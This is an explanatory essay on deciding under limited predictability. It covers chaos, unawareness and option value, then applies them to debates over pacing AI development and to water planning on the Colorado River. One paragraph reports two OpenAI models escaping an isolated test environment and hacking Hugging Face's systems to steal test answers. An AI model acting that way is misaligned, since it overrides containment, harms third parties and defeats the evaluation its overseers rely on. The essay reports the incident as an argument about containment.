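# Making decisions whose consequences lie beyond what can be predicted

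## What a predictability horizon is and how it affects a decision

Many decisions have effects that continue long after anyone can forecast them. A government that licenses a technology or drains a wetland can estimate the results for some years ahead, but its estimates for later years get worse and are eventually no better than guesses. Economists, philosophers and policy analysts disagree about what a person should do in that position. Some advise keeping options open until people know more. Others look for policies that do tolerably well in many possible futures, or take precautions against the worst one. Still others give later effects less weight, or leave out the effects that nobody can judge.

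The predictability horizon of a quantity is how far ahead it can be forecast better than by chance or a simple base rate, such as the long-run average. Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues (2024) call much the same thing the "forecast limit" in *The ecological forecast limit revisited*. To compute it, they need observations to check the forecast against, a measure of the forecast's error, and a tolerance, which is the largest acceptable error. The tolerance often comes from a benchmark forecast, and it depends on the user. A temperature forecast with a 2°C margin of error may be good enough for most people but useless to a farmer with a crop at risk.

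A predictability horizon depends, first of all, on the quantity being predicted. Nearly everyone who will be sixty in 2060 is alive now, so a demographer can estimate their number with fair accuracy, but nobody can say who will win an election that year. National borders change slowly too, and a person who expects the map of 2046 to look much like today's will probably be right about most of it. That forecast easily beats chance, but it can't beat a benchmark of "no change" because it is the same forecast, so the choice of benchmark matters here too. Horizons also vary widely within weather. In 2019 Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, put the practical limit for day-to-day weather at around ten days, with much less room to improve forecasts of small things like thunderstorms. Yet some features of El Niño, the recurrent warming of the tropical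 Pacific, are predictable more than a month ahead, according to a passage from the meteorologist Edward Lorenz in *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*.

A predictability horizon depends on the forecaster as well as on the system being forecast. The ten-day horizon that Zhang and colleagues reported had been seven days three decades earlier, when the atmosphere was the same but the tools were worse. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the four versions of one AI weather model, Pangu-Weather, which step forward by 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version had skill for 9.3 days, while the 1-hour version lost it after 2.0. The figures for human judgement are far less settled. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, niplav used data from two forecasting websites and got horizons from under a day to longer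 than the age of the universe, depending on the method.

### Small errors that grow

Why do forecasts run out at all? One reason is that small mistakes about the present get bigger. No set of instruments measures the atmosphere exactly, and in a chaotic system two nearly identical starting points lead to quite different weather. Suppose the error starts at size δ, doubles every T days, and makes the forecast worthless once it reaches size ε. Counting the doublings gives the horizon, a version of the relation in *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025):

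horizon = T × log₂(ε / δ)

If a forecast's error starts at 1 unit, doubles every two days and ruins the forecast at 32 units, the predictability horizon is five doublings, or ten days, away. If better instruments cut the starting error to 0.1 units, the error has to grow 320-fold, which takes about 8.3 doublings, or 16.6 days. Measuring ten times more precisely therefore extends the horizon by only about 6.6 days. The next tenfold improvement adds another 6.6 days, and a thousandfold improvement in all brings the horizon to just under thirty days.

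In real weather, reducing the starting error seems to gain less time than this. Lorenz (1982), in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, compared forecasts that a European centre had made for the same day at different ranges, which is like running one model from slightly different starting points. Small errors doubled in about 2.4 days. They grew more slowly as they got larger and levelled off once the two forecasts were no more alike than two chosen at random. At that doubling rate, a tenfold cut in the starting error should add eight days. Zhang and colleagues made such a cut in a much finer model and gained up to five. The two figures come from different models, but Lorenz had already given a reason to expect a gain of less than eight days. His model left out thunderstorms and other small features, whose errors double in hours or minutes. Even if the large-scale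 weather were known perfectly at the start, errors spreading from these features would affect the large-scale forecast within a day or so.

If the first halving of the error extends the forecast by two days, the next by one, the next by half a day and so on, all the halvings together never extend it by more than four days. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) gives the general condition: if the growth rate of errors rises fast enough as they shrink, the horizon is strictly finite, and no measurement can extend it further.

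Researchers still dispute whether the atmosphere has such a limit, and where it lies. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions of an AI weather model, GraphCast, until its forecasts fitted the actual weather of 2020. Errors at ten days fell by 86 percent, and some skill lasted to at least 33 days. Forecasters can't do this in real time, because it requires knowing the weather they are trying to predict. Part of the gain came from compensating for GraphCast's own faults, since the same starting conditions cut errors in another AI model, Pangu-Weather, by only 21 percent at best. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that tiny errors generally don't grow explosively in AI weather models, apparently because the training data leave out the small, fast motions that drive this growth. Skillful long-range forecasts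 from such a model are therefore rather weak evidence about the atmosphere's own limit.

Tarsney (2020) writes in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that if the features of society that determine the long-run effects of our actions are chaotic in this way, attempts to steer the far future may fail simply because nobody can measure the present well enough.

### Discoveries that nobody has made yet

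The growth of knowledge is another source of the horizon, and better measurement does not help with it. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, that nobody can predict that growth by rational or scientific methods, and that nobody can therefore predict the course of history. The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Popper's defence of that claim, which appears in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, is that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." An essay in Mises Wire explains that a person who could predict a piece of future knowledge would already have it. For example, somebody who had a clear idea in 1957 of the internet and how it would work would, to that extent, have invented it.

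Popper's argument rules out predicting the content of a discovery, but a person can still expect a discovery without knowing what it will be. A forecaster in 1957 could sensibly have bet that sending messages would get cheaper, but could not have worked out consequences that depended on the details of future discoveries. How much the argument shortens a horizon therefore depends on the quantity being predicted. It hardly shortens the horizon for the number of sixty-year-olds in 2060, barring some great medical advance, but it shortens the horizon a good deal for anything that depends on what laboratories find.

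### Outcomes that nobody has thought of

A forecaster may also leave out a possibility altogether. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* uses a simplified case from Australia in the 1920s, where the prickly pear, an imported cactus, was overrunning the land. A conservationist can release a moth that may eat the cactus, or keep uprooting it by hand. The table shows the decision, with invented values in brackets.

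| | The moth eats the cactus | The moth leaves the cactus alone |
|---|---|---|
| Release the moth | Cactus gone (100) | Cactus thrives, money wasted (−10) |
| Keep uprooting | Cactus thrives (0) | Cactus thrives (0) |

A modern reader will notice that the table has no column for the possibility that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself. It also lacks rows for other options, such as a chemical aimed at the cactus. Steele and Stefánsson call this limited awareness, or unawareness for short. By their definition, a person is aware of a possibility if she could factor it into the decision without more evidence or reflection. Unawareness can result from forgetfulness or from the state of science. As far as anyone can tell, the Icelanders who built the country's first hydropower plant in 1904 did not consider that it was better for the climate than coal.

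The moth did in fact wipe out the cactus. Other pest controls that Australians imported ended badly, which is the sort of record that teaches people to expect surprises without telling them which ones. *Unintended Consequences*, a paper from March 2026, has a simple way to represent this. In *Unintended Consequences* (2026) each action gets a probability ξ of producing something unforeseeable, and a single number v* stands for how good or bad the unforeseeable would be:

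value of an action = ξ × v* + (1 − ξ) × its ordinary expected value

Suppose releasing the moth has an ordinary value of 45 and a one-in-ten chance of a surprise, while uprooting has a value of 0 and no chance of a surprise. Releasing the moth is then the better choice as long as v*, the value assigned to a surprise, is above −405. In the model, v* is the agent's subjective estimate, and two sensible people's estimates could differ by thousands.

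### Which part of the calculation goes missing

The "ordinary value" in that sum is an expected value, which is found by multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and adding the results. If the conservationist thinks there is an even chance that the moth will eat the cactus, releasing the moth is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−10) = 45, compared with 0 for uprooting. Releasing it is the better choice whenever that chance is above one in eleven. The calculation needs a list of outcomes, with a probability and a value for each, and people can lack these in different ways.

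Under risk, all the inputs are available, as they are at a roulette table. Under deep uncertainty, people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. This definition is close to the wording of *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a guide from the American research organisation RAND. One entomologist might put the chance that the moth eats the cactus at one in twenty and another at one in two, with no trial that would settle it. The conservationist should keep uprooting if the first is right and release the moth if the second is. Under unawareness, the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. The conservationist's table might omit a column in which the moth devastates native plants, worth −1,000. Giving that outcome a 5 percent chance, taken from the chance that the moth does nothing, lowers the value of release from 45 to −4.5 and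 reverses the advice.

Past the predictability horizon, a forecaster can no longer say whether an outcome is more likely after one choice than after another. The forecaster often still has a base rate for the outcome, and may well still know how good or bad it would be. For example, a person can be quite sure that a ruined ecosystem in 2200 would be bad without having any idea how likely it is.

A forecast is useful for a decision only if it predicts a difference between the options' outcomes, and that difference matters. Tarsney's paper examines longtermism, the view that the far future mainly determines what people ought to do. He writes the difference as a gap between two probabilities, |Pr(S at time t, given option 1) − Pr(S at time t, given option 2)|, where S is some state of the world worth caring about. He can predict with confidence that the observable universe will contain more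 than 100 stars in a billion years, but nobody's choice affects that. He can also predict that aiming a laser pointer at the sky tonight will change where some photons are in a billion years, but nobody has a reason to care.

A decision can be easier than the forecasting record suggests, because people can choose well without predicting the future as a whole if they can tell how the options' outcomes would differ. A town that cannot predict the year in which the river will flood may still know that a dyke will reduce the damage whenever it does.

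The philosopher G. E. Moore considered effects too distant to predict in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He thought that people can calculate the effects of their actions only within an "immediate" future, and that nobody rational would rely on a forecast reaching beyond "a few centuries at most". But he argued that to call one action even probably better than another, a person must assume that the later effects will not generally reverse the balance of the earlier ones, and that ignorance of the later effects is no evidence for this assumption. He suggested it might be justified by showing that an action changes a few things nearby a great deal but, after long enough, leaves only trifling changes spread over a wide area. He admitted that without a proof, nobody has grounds for calling any action probably right. Some later philosophers think that certain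 choices involve weighty reasons on both sides about the long run and no way to balance them, which they call complex cluelessness.

Moore's suggestion is plausible for most everyday choices, but much less so for irreversible ones, which are impossible or impractical to undo. The conservationist can stop uprooting cactus at any time, but she cannot remove the moths once they are breeding across Queensland. A difference between her two options will therefore last as long as the moths do, whether or not she can forecast its value.

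### Three policies on the pace of AI

Companies and governments now face a choice of this kind about how fast to develop AI. At full speed, developers build more capable systems as fast as money, computing power and competition allow, and deal with harms as they come up. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without necessarily stopping it. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing, noting that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants slower gains so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. He co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to slow down. A prolonged halt would stop the development of more capable systems for years, probably under an international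 agreement. Amodei has called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build such systems first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks people are more than a year or two from knowing how to ensure the safety of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

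## Keeping options open until more is known

If the conservationist waits a year before releasing the moth, she can still release it next year, and by then an entomologist may have found out what else it eats. If she releases it now, the same discovery will come too late for her to use.

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a piece of wild land that a planner can build on now or later. Building would destroy the wild land permanently. Nobody yet knows how much people will come to value it, but they will know more in time. A planner who compares only building now with never building overlooks a third option, which is to wait and build later if few people turn out to care about the land. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the planner should count the loss of this option against building now. This holds even for a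 planner who has no dislike of risk and cares only about expected value.

Claude Henry reached much the same conclusion that year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* by examining a common shortcut. Planners often replace each uncertain quantity with its average and then solve the problem as though nothing were uncertain. This calculation leaves out the advantage of being able to respond to new information, so they choose irreversible projects too often. When people expect to learn more later, an irreversible choice tends to become less attractive now. Economists call this the "irreversibility effect". Quasi-option value is their term for the gain from being able to use new information because one has postponed such a choice.

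### What a year's delay is worth

Suppose a government can approve a new technology now or in a year, and nobody can withdraw it after approval. The technology has a 0.8 chance of being safe. If it is safe, it brings a gain of 100, and if it is unsafe, it brings a loss of 200. Waiting a year reduces the gain by 10.

| | Safe (chance 0.8) | Unsafe (chance 0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed now | 100 | −200 | 40 |
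| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | 90 | 0 | 72 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then proceed | 90 | −200 | 32 |

If the government waits a year and learns nothing, it will still approve the technology, because approving is worth 32 and giving up is worth 0. The quasi-option value is the amount that learning adds to the value of waiting, which is 72 − 32 = 40. This equals the expected loss that learning lets the government avoid, 0.2 × 200 = 40.

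Nobody can promise that a year of study will settle the matter. If p is the chance that it does, and the government otherwise learns nothing, then

value of waiting = 72p + 32(1 − p) = 32 + 40p

This is more than 40, the value of proceeding, whenever p, the chance of a clear answer, is above 0.2. Waiting is then the better choice, even though the technology is probably safe and approving it now has a positive expected value.

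The threshold depends heavily on the other numbers. If delay reduced the gain by 30, waiting would make sense only if the chance of an answer were above 0.6. If delay reduced it by more than 50, waiting would not make sense even if an answer were certain. A government that is already 96 percent sure the technology is safe also does better by proceeding, which gets it 88, than by waiting for a definite answer, which gets it only 86.4.

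New information also has value for a decision only if it could change that decision. If a study will move the government's estimate of safety from 0.8 to either 0.7 or 0.9, the government will approve the technology whatever the study finds, because even at 0.7 the expected value after the delay is still positive, at 3. The study may be excellent science, but its quasi-option value is zero, and waiting for it loses 8 in value.

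Amodei makes this kind of judgement about AI. He thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to show the deception and cheating that researchers needed to study. He believes that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In the terms of the example, he thinks p was low in 2023 and is high now. Others dispute whether a slowdown would produce the knowledge needed.

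### Quasi-option value and real option value

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck studied the problem in business and finance in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year. Widgets sell for $200 now. Next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now has an expected value of $600, so by the usual test the firm should build. But if it waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the expected value is $773. The difference, $173, is the real option value.

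Real option value therefore compares waiting with acting now, while quasi-option value compares waiting and learning with waiting and not learning. With a certain answer in the technology example, the real option value is 72 − 40 = 32 and the quasi-option value is 40. The gap of 8 is the expected cost of a year's delay. Fisher argued in 2000 that the two measures were the same, but they can lead to different decisions if a reader treats any positive "option value" as a reason to wait. With p at 0.1, the quasi-option value is still positive, at 4, but waiting is worth 36 and proceeding is worth 40, so the government should proceed. When someone defends a delay by citing its option value, it is worth asking whether they have subtracted the cost of the delay.

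### When expected learning does not favour caution

In the technology example, the government learns by waiting and must choose all or nothing. Many businesses can start on a small scale, and the prospect of learning from a trial is a reason for them to start early. Suppose a company with twenty branches is thinking of adopting some AI software and can pilot it in one branch now and adopt it in the others later. The gains and losses are those of the technology example, spread evenly over the branches, and a year's pilot will settle whether the software is safe. If it is, the pilot branch gets its full gain of 5 and the other nineteen together get 85.5 after the delay. If it is not, the company loses 10 and stops. The pilot has an expected value of 0.8 × 90.5 − 0.2 × 10 = 70.4, compared with 40 for adopting the software everywhere at once. If only a trial can reveal the problem, waiting a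 year without one and then adopting the software everywhere has an expected value of 32.

The pilot is low-risk because a bad result stays inside one branch. The developers of the most capable AI can't count on that containment. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes how two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment in the summer of 2026 and hacked into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test they were taking. The damage was small, but it affected a company that had no part in the test.

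Choices that are a matter of degree are harder to reason about. Larry Epstein studied them in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980). Let x be the size of today's commitment, and let J(x, π) be the best result a person can expect once new information has led her to beliefs π. Better information spreads her possible later beliefs further apart. If the marginal value of commitment, ∂J/∂x, is concave in π, this spreading lowers its average, and she should commit less today. If it is convex, she should commit more. If it is neither, there is no general answer. So whether expecting better information should make her commit more or less depends on how today's choice affects what she will want to do later.

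Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich took up the case of a pollutant that accumulates, such as carbon dioxide, in *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility* (2000). People who expect to find out how harmful it is can cut their emissions later if the news is bad. That makes a unit emitted today less dangerous, which is a reason to emit more of it. On the other hand, people who will respond to the news face a more variable future, and a prudent person keeps something in reserve for that. For a standard family of utility functions u, the second consideration wins only if

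−u‴/u″ > 2 × (−u″/u′)

The left side measures prudence, the tendency to save against an uncertain future, and −u″/u′ measures aversion to risk. If relative risk aversion is a constant γ, and c is consumption, the condition becomes (γ + 1)/c > 2γ/c, which simplifies to γ < 1. Economists often use values of one or more. At exactly one, the prospect of better science makes no difference to emissions today, and above one it increases them. These results assume that people can adjust their later emissions freely. If they would want to take back some of what they had already emitted, and can't, the irreversibility effect favours lower emissions today, and which effect is larger depends on the parameter values.

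The wait-or-proceed example supports holding back from a single step that nobody can reverse. The pace of AI is a matter of degree, so the example does not show that a somewhat slower pace is better whenever people expect to learn something.

Prevention can be irreversible too. Suppose a town can build a sea wall at an unrecoverable cost of 60, and there is an even chance that the sea will rise enough for the wall to prevent damage of 150. Building now has an expected value of 0.5 × 150 − 60 = 15. Waiting to find out whether the sea will rise avoids building a useless wall, but if it does rise, the town will suffer damage of 20 in the meantime. Waiting has an expected value of 0.5 × (150 − 20 − 60) = 35. The town should put off building the wall, for the same reason that Arrow and Fisher's planner should put off building on wild land. Option value favours whichever course leaves more choices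 open, so a person has to compare how hard each would be to undo.

### Preparing to regulate AI without regulating it yet

Laws can be as hard to take back as sea walls. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, advise governments to avoid heavy regulation of AI for now and to build up their capacity to regulate it well if the need becomes clear. They start from four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that within ten years AI will bring about a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. They call such AI transformative.
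- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what risks and benefits it will bring, or how best to deal with them.
- A technology that powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will need some government oversight.
- The institutions for this take years to build.

The argument depends heavily on the fourth assumption. If a government could hire experts and set up secure testing in a few weeks, it could wait until the danger was clear before acting.

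Most of the measures that Winter and Bullock propose would give governments information. Companies would publish their safety policies and report more sensitive details to an agency in confidence, and auditors would check that they followed their own plans. Reporting need not be much work. Winter and Bullock estimate that a rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. Employees who reported serious dangers would get legal protection, even if their employer had broken no law. Governments would also test models themselves, pay enough to hire good people, and perhaps keep a reserve of outside experts for emergencies. They would help companies protect their model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, because a government can't hold back a system that a foreign power has already stolen.

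They also want rules that officials can update. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model it was built on. Legislators would have had to pass a new bill to cover models like it.

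The same reasoning makes Winter and Bullock wary of deregulating in haste. In 2025 Congress considered stopping the states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, before it had passed any federal law to replace them. The Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock point out that only 27 bills became law in 2023, so Congress would have been unlikely to reverse the ban once it was in force. They see a strict licensing system and a ban on state laws as similar mistakes, because each would commit the country to a policy before anyone knew enough.

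Their case for spending is less careful. They think governments should be willing to spend an almost unlimited amount of money and effort on these measures, and that even a 5 percent chance of some positive effect would justify the cost a thousand times over. Whether it would depends on how large the effect is. Money and skilled people are also limited, and a government that puts them into a measure with a 95 percent chance of failing cannot put them into a better one. The argument supports spending much more than governments do now, but they would still need to compare one measure with another.

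Radical optionality resembles Arrow and Fisher's model, but their planner leaves the land undeveloped while she learns, whereas this policy lets companies keep developing AI while the government puts off regulation. The government can still choose how to regulate later, but by then companies may already have built a dangerous system. The policy works only if a warning comes, and the government acts on it, before any irreversible harm. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may at some point no longer be enough. They still oppose restricting development now, partly because research would continue in authoritarian states, and partly because new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run.

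### The option to slow development down

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter signed by frontier lab employees in July 2026, calls for the ability to slow AI development. It says society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight, because AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The letter does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thinks so many people were able to sign because they could support preparations without believing it was time to use them. Dean Ball of OpenAI, for example, said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent.

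The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. But they made up about 4 percent of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and nearly 10 percent at Anthropic alone, according to a count from the day the statement came out, which Mowshowitz reproduces. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt, welcomed the statement but thought it much too mild. He thought the signatories should have asked for an option to stop before automated research gets out of control.

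Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, gives the fullest argument for having such an option. He works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. He argues that making AI safe takes time, and that if there are realistic situations in which people need to slow down to survive, a society that cannot slow down is in effect planning to die in those situations. He calls developing the ability to slow down "building the brakes", and thinks the case for it is stronger than the case for any particular slowdown.

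Carlsmith also estimates how much a year's delay in building superintelligence must reduce risk to be worthwhile. He assumes that about 0.75 percent of people die each year, that civilisation faces a 0.1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe from causes other than AI, and that safe superintelligence would end both. A further year of delay is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The lower figure is for somebody who cares mainly about the survival of civilisation, and the higher one is for somebody who cares mainly about people alive today. Carlsmith thinks a slowdown would easily pass this test for the first few years, though maybe not for decades. As in the technology example, the test compares the harm done by a year's delay with the expected loss it avoids. He therefore disagrees with campaigners who would keep a pause in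 force until somebody can prove that AI is safe. He thinks a pause should end once another year would add very little safety.

Carlsmith expects any means of slowing AI development to become less effective over time. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months as researchers find better methods. If the leading developer paused and such progress continued elsewhere, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Governments can monitor large data centres fairly easily, but ruling out secret research would require surveillance that Carlsmith finds frightening in itself. He also worries that strong international controls would concentrate power or give away the lead of democratic countries. He therefore prefers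 a series of checks, with each new stage of development approved once it is safe enough, to one long pause.

### Brakes that nobody uses

One objection to keeping options open is that an option is worthless if nobody will ever use it. To test this with the technology example, suppose the government approves the technology now but first spends k on ways to stop it later. If the technology is unsafe, there is a chance q that somebody notices and stops it before the loss of 200. If it is safe, there is a chance f that somebody stops it anyway and loses the gain of 100.

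value of the brakes = 0.2 × 200 × q − 0.8 × 100 × f − k = 40q − 80f − k

The brakes are worth nothing if q is zero, but even with q at 0.25, and no false alarms, the government should be willing to pay up to 10 for them. Very reliable brakes can be better than waiting. With q at 0.9, no false alarms and a cost of 2, proceeding with brakes is worth 74, compared with 72 for waiting a year and learning the truth.

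False alarms do a lot of harm in this calculation because the technology is probably safe. If the chance of a mistaken stop is even half the chance of a justified one, the brakes do as much harm as good. Winter and Bullock discuss the danger that regulators with new powers will start to see problems that call for using them. They reply that elected politicians should oversee the regulators, and that most of their proposals only help governments to find things out. They also decided against recommending wider emergency powers, which a government could turn on its opponents. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version of the argument, admits he cannot promise that nobody will abuse the new powers. A mistaken stop does much less damage if it is temporary. If it causes a year's delay, and so loses 10 of the gain, the term 80f falls to 8f. That is a reason to build brakes that release automatically unless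 somebody renews the decision.

More people worry that q is close to zero, because of the pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likens the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. A reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter doubted that the US government would give up control over an important military technology because some employees had signed a letter, and recalled that physicists had little influence on nuclear weapons policy.

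Carlsmith replies that the race may not be a prisoner's dilemma. He imagines two countries and puts the chance of human extinction at 50 percent if the first builds superintelligence before the second, 60 percent if the second builds it first, and 10 percent if neither rushes. The first country has good reason to race if its rival is racing, but if its rival is holding back, racing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and winning may well not be worth that. Each country then wants to do whatever the other does. In such a game, a firm belief that the other side will race can start the race, and visible preparations to slow down can help prevent it. But the argument holds only if both governments believe in the danger. Carlsmith grants that a government that thinks the risk is imaginary will race regardless, and may not even want an agreement.

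He is more hopeful about rules within one country, where a government can already make companies obey. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, also suggest that the United States might start with its own companies. They argue that this would slow China as well, because the American models that Chinese companies could copy or steal from would be less advanced. How far a country can slow down while its rivals keep going is a large question in itself.

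Political will can also change faster than institutions can. Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Canadian members of parliament that there was no political will to stop the advance of AI, but that countries should build the ability to do so anyway (testimony on openparliament.ca). Carlsmith points to the Second World War, when the Allies mobilised between 60 and 80 million people against a threat they took seriously. If public opinion turns suddenly, a government that cannot verify compliance with an agreement will not be able to make much use of the change.

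Events since July give some support to this reply. In September Amodei, who had signed the statement, went from wanting the option to calling for its use. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on one Saturday. Anthropic went further at the end of November. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

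So q is probably above zero, though these steps are small. A company that can accept a six-week delay might still refuse one that would lose it the lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive wants to slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that by racing towards superintelligence Anthropic encourages other companies to race. The lawmakers behind three of the strongest state AI safety laws did not want to wait for the federal government, and in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) they called on the companies to set up a framework for mutual pacing immediately.

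Even people who are willing to use the brakes have to decide when. Evidence of danger is likely to be disputed, and some company or government will always have a reason to wait longer. Winter and Bullock suggest conditional rules, which legislators pass in advance and which take effect only if a specified event occurs, such as a model passing a test for a dangerous ability. Such a rule can raise q because nobody has to find the courage to act when the event occurs, but it can only cover dangers that somebody has thought of.

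## Choosing policies that do acceptably in many futures

A computer can test a policy against far more futures than a committee could discuss. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, used this ability as the basis for a method of long-term planning. They observed that quantitative analysis rarely looked more than a few decades ahead, largely because well-known failures of prediction had discouraged people from trying. Hardly anyone had foreseen the sudden and peaceful end of the Cold War, for example. They proposed that planners ask which actions today will serve people's long-term interests, instead of asking what the long-term future will bring.

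They argued that any single forecast of the distant future is bound to be wrong, so a policy designed around it may fail when something else happens. A robust policy does reasonably well in thousands of very different futures, so nobody has to predict which one will happen, though it may not be the best policy in any of them. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, adds that prediction-based methods can often undermine trust. An opponent can attack the forecast behind a policy, even if the policy would still make sense with a different forecast.

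Researchers at RAND were arguing about imperfect models in 1982, when Britain sent a fleet to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina. Sceptics of RAND's combat simulations challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying that the simulations were meant to give insight. The sceptics wondered what insight could come from a model whose predictions nobody trusted. One answer is that the British could decide which forces to send without predicting the war. A model too crude to predict a battle may still be good enough to show that a certain fleet would lose most versions of it.

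### Robust Decision Making on the Colorado River

The method, now called Robust Decision Making, has five steps, which planners often repeat. The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states followed them in their 2012 study of the Colorado River, which supplies water to nearly 40 million people.

The people involved first list what they could do, what they cannot control and how they will judge the results, and analysts build a model that connects these. On the Colorado River, the possible actions included desalination, reuse of wastewater, and conservation on farms and in cities. The main uncertainties were streamflow and demand. The two main goals were to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet and to send enough water from the upper states to the lower ones.

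The analysts then ran each policy through 23,508 simulated futures extending to 2060. They created these by combining 1,959 possible streamflow sequences with six demand projections and two assumptions about reservoir operations. Some of the streamflow sequences came from historical records and reconstructions of the more distant past, and others from climate models.

Next, they use an algorithm to look for the conditions in which a policy fails. It searches the results for a short description that separates most failures from most successes. Under the existing management, the lower states were at risk if the river's long-term average flow dropped below 15 million acre-feet a year (about 18.5 cubic kilometres) and there was also an eight-year drought in which the flow averaged less than 13 million. In the climate projections, all of which were at least 2°F warmer, this could happen even with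 slightly more rain and snow than in the past.

The planners can now revise the policy to deal with those conditions. On the Colorado, they put together four packages of projects. One focused on reliable supply and another on the environment. A third included every project in either of those two, and a fourth included only the projects found in both.

Finally, analysts compare the trade-offs. In futures with a declining supply, the reliability package and the all-inclusive package left Lake Mead critically low in the fewest years, but they cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. The environmental package protected the lake less well but cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion. The study did not identify a best package. The states and the Bureau went ahead with the projects they were least likely to regret.

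### Plans with signposts and triggers

When Lempert and colleagues tried their method on global sustainable development, they found that no fixed strategy was robust. They therefore recommend adaptive plans, which change as information comes in. Planners decide in advance which indicators to watch, called signposts, and which values, called triggers, will set off the next action.

Under the packages for the Colorado, managers in each simulated year checked the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell, a reservoir upstream, and the river's flow over the previous five years. If these fell below preset values, the managers started the next project on a list ranked by cost-effectiveness. Keeping the existing system unchanged did badly in dry futures, and building every project at once wasted money in wet ones. The adaptive packages did tolerably in both, though some still built too little in the driest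 futures and too much in the wettest. Raising the preset values so that projects started sooner protected Lake Mead in more futures but cost more.

Analysts later sketched what such a plan might require. If conditions resembled those of recent years, the basin would need 2.1 million acre-feet a year of extra supply or savings by 2030. If the evidence by then suggested a severe decline, that amount would rise to more than 3.6 million for the following decade.

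Signposts can take a long time to resolve uncertainty. The analysts imagined a planner who in 2012 gave a 25 percent chance to a severe decline, 50 percent to a milder one and 25 percent to none. They then simulated a future in which the decline was severe. By 2040 she had ruled out the possibility of no decline but was still unsure how bad the decline would be.

The river's planners have kept to this approach. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) judges proposed operating rules by how wide a range of streamflows they can handle and which streamflows are likely to make them fail. The final study tested each proposal against 400 streamflow sequences, according to a conference abstract from RiverWare (2026), the software used in the modelling. In August the Interior Department (2026) issued detailed guidelines for only 2027 and 2028, within a ten-year framework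 that leaves a broad range open for later years.

### Minimax regret

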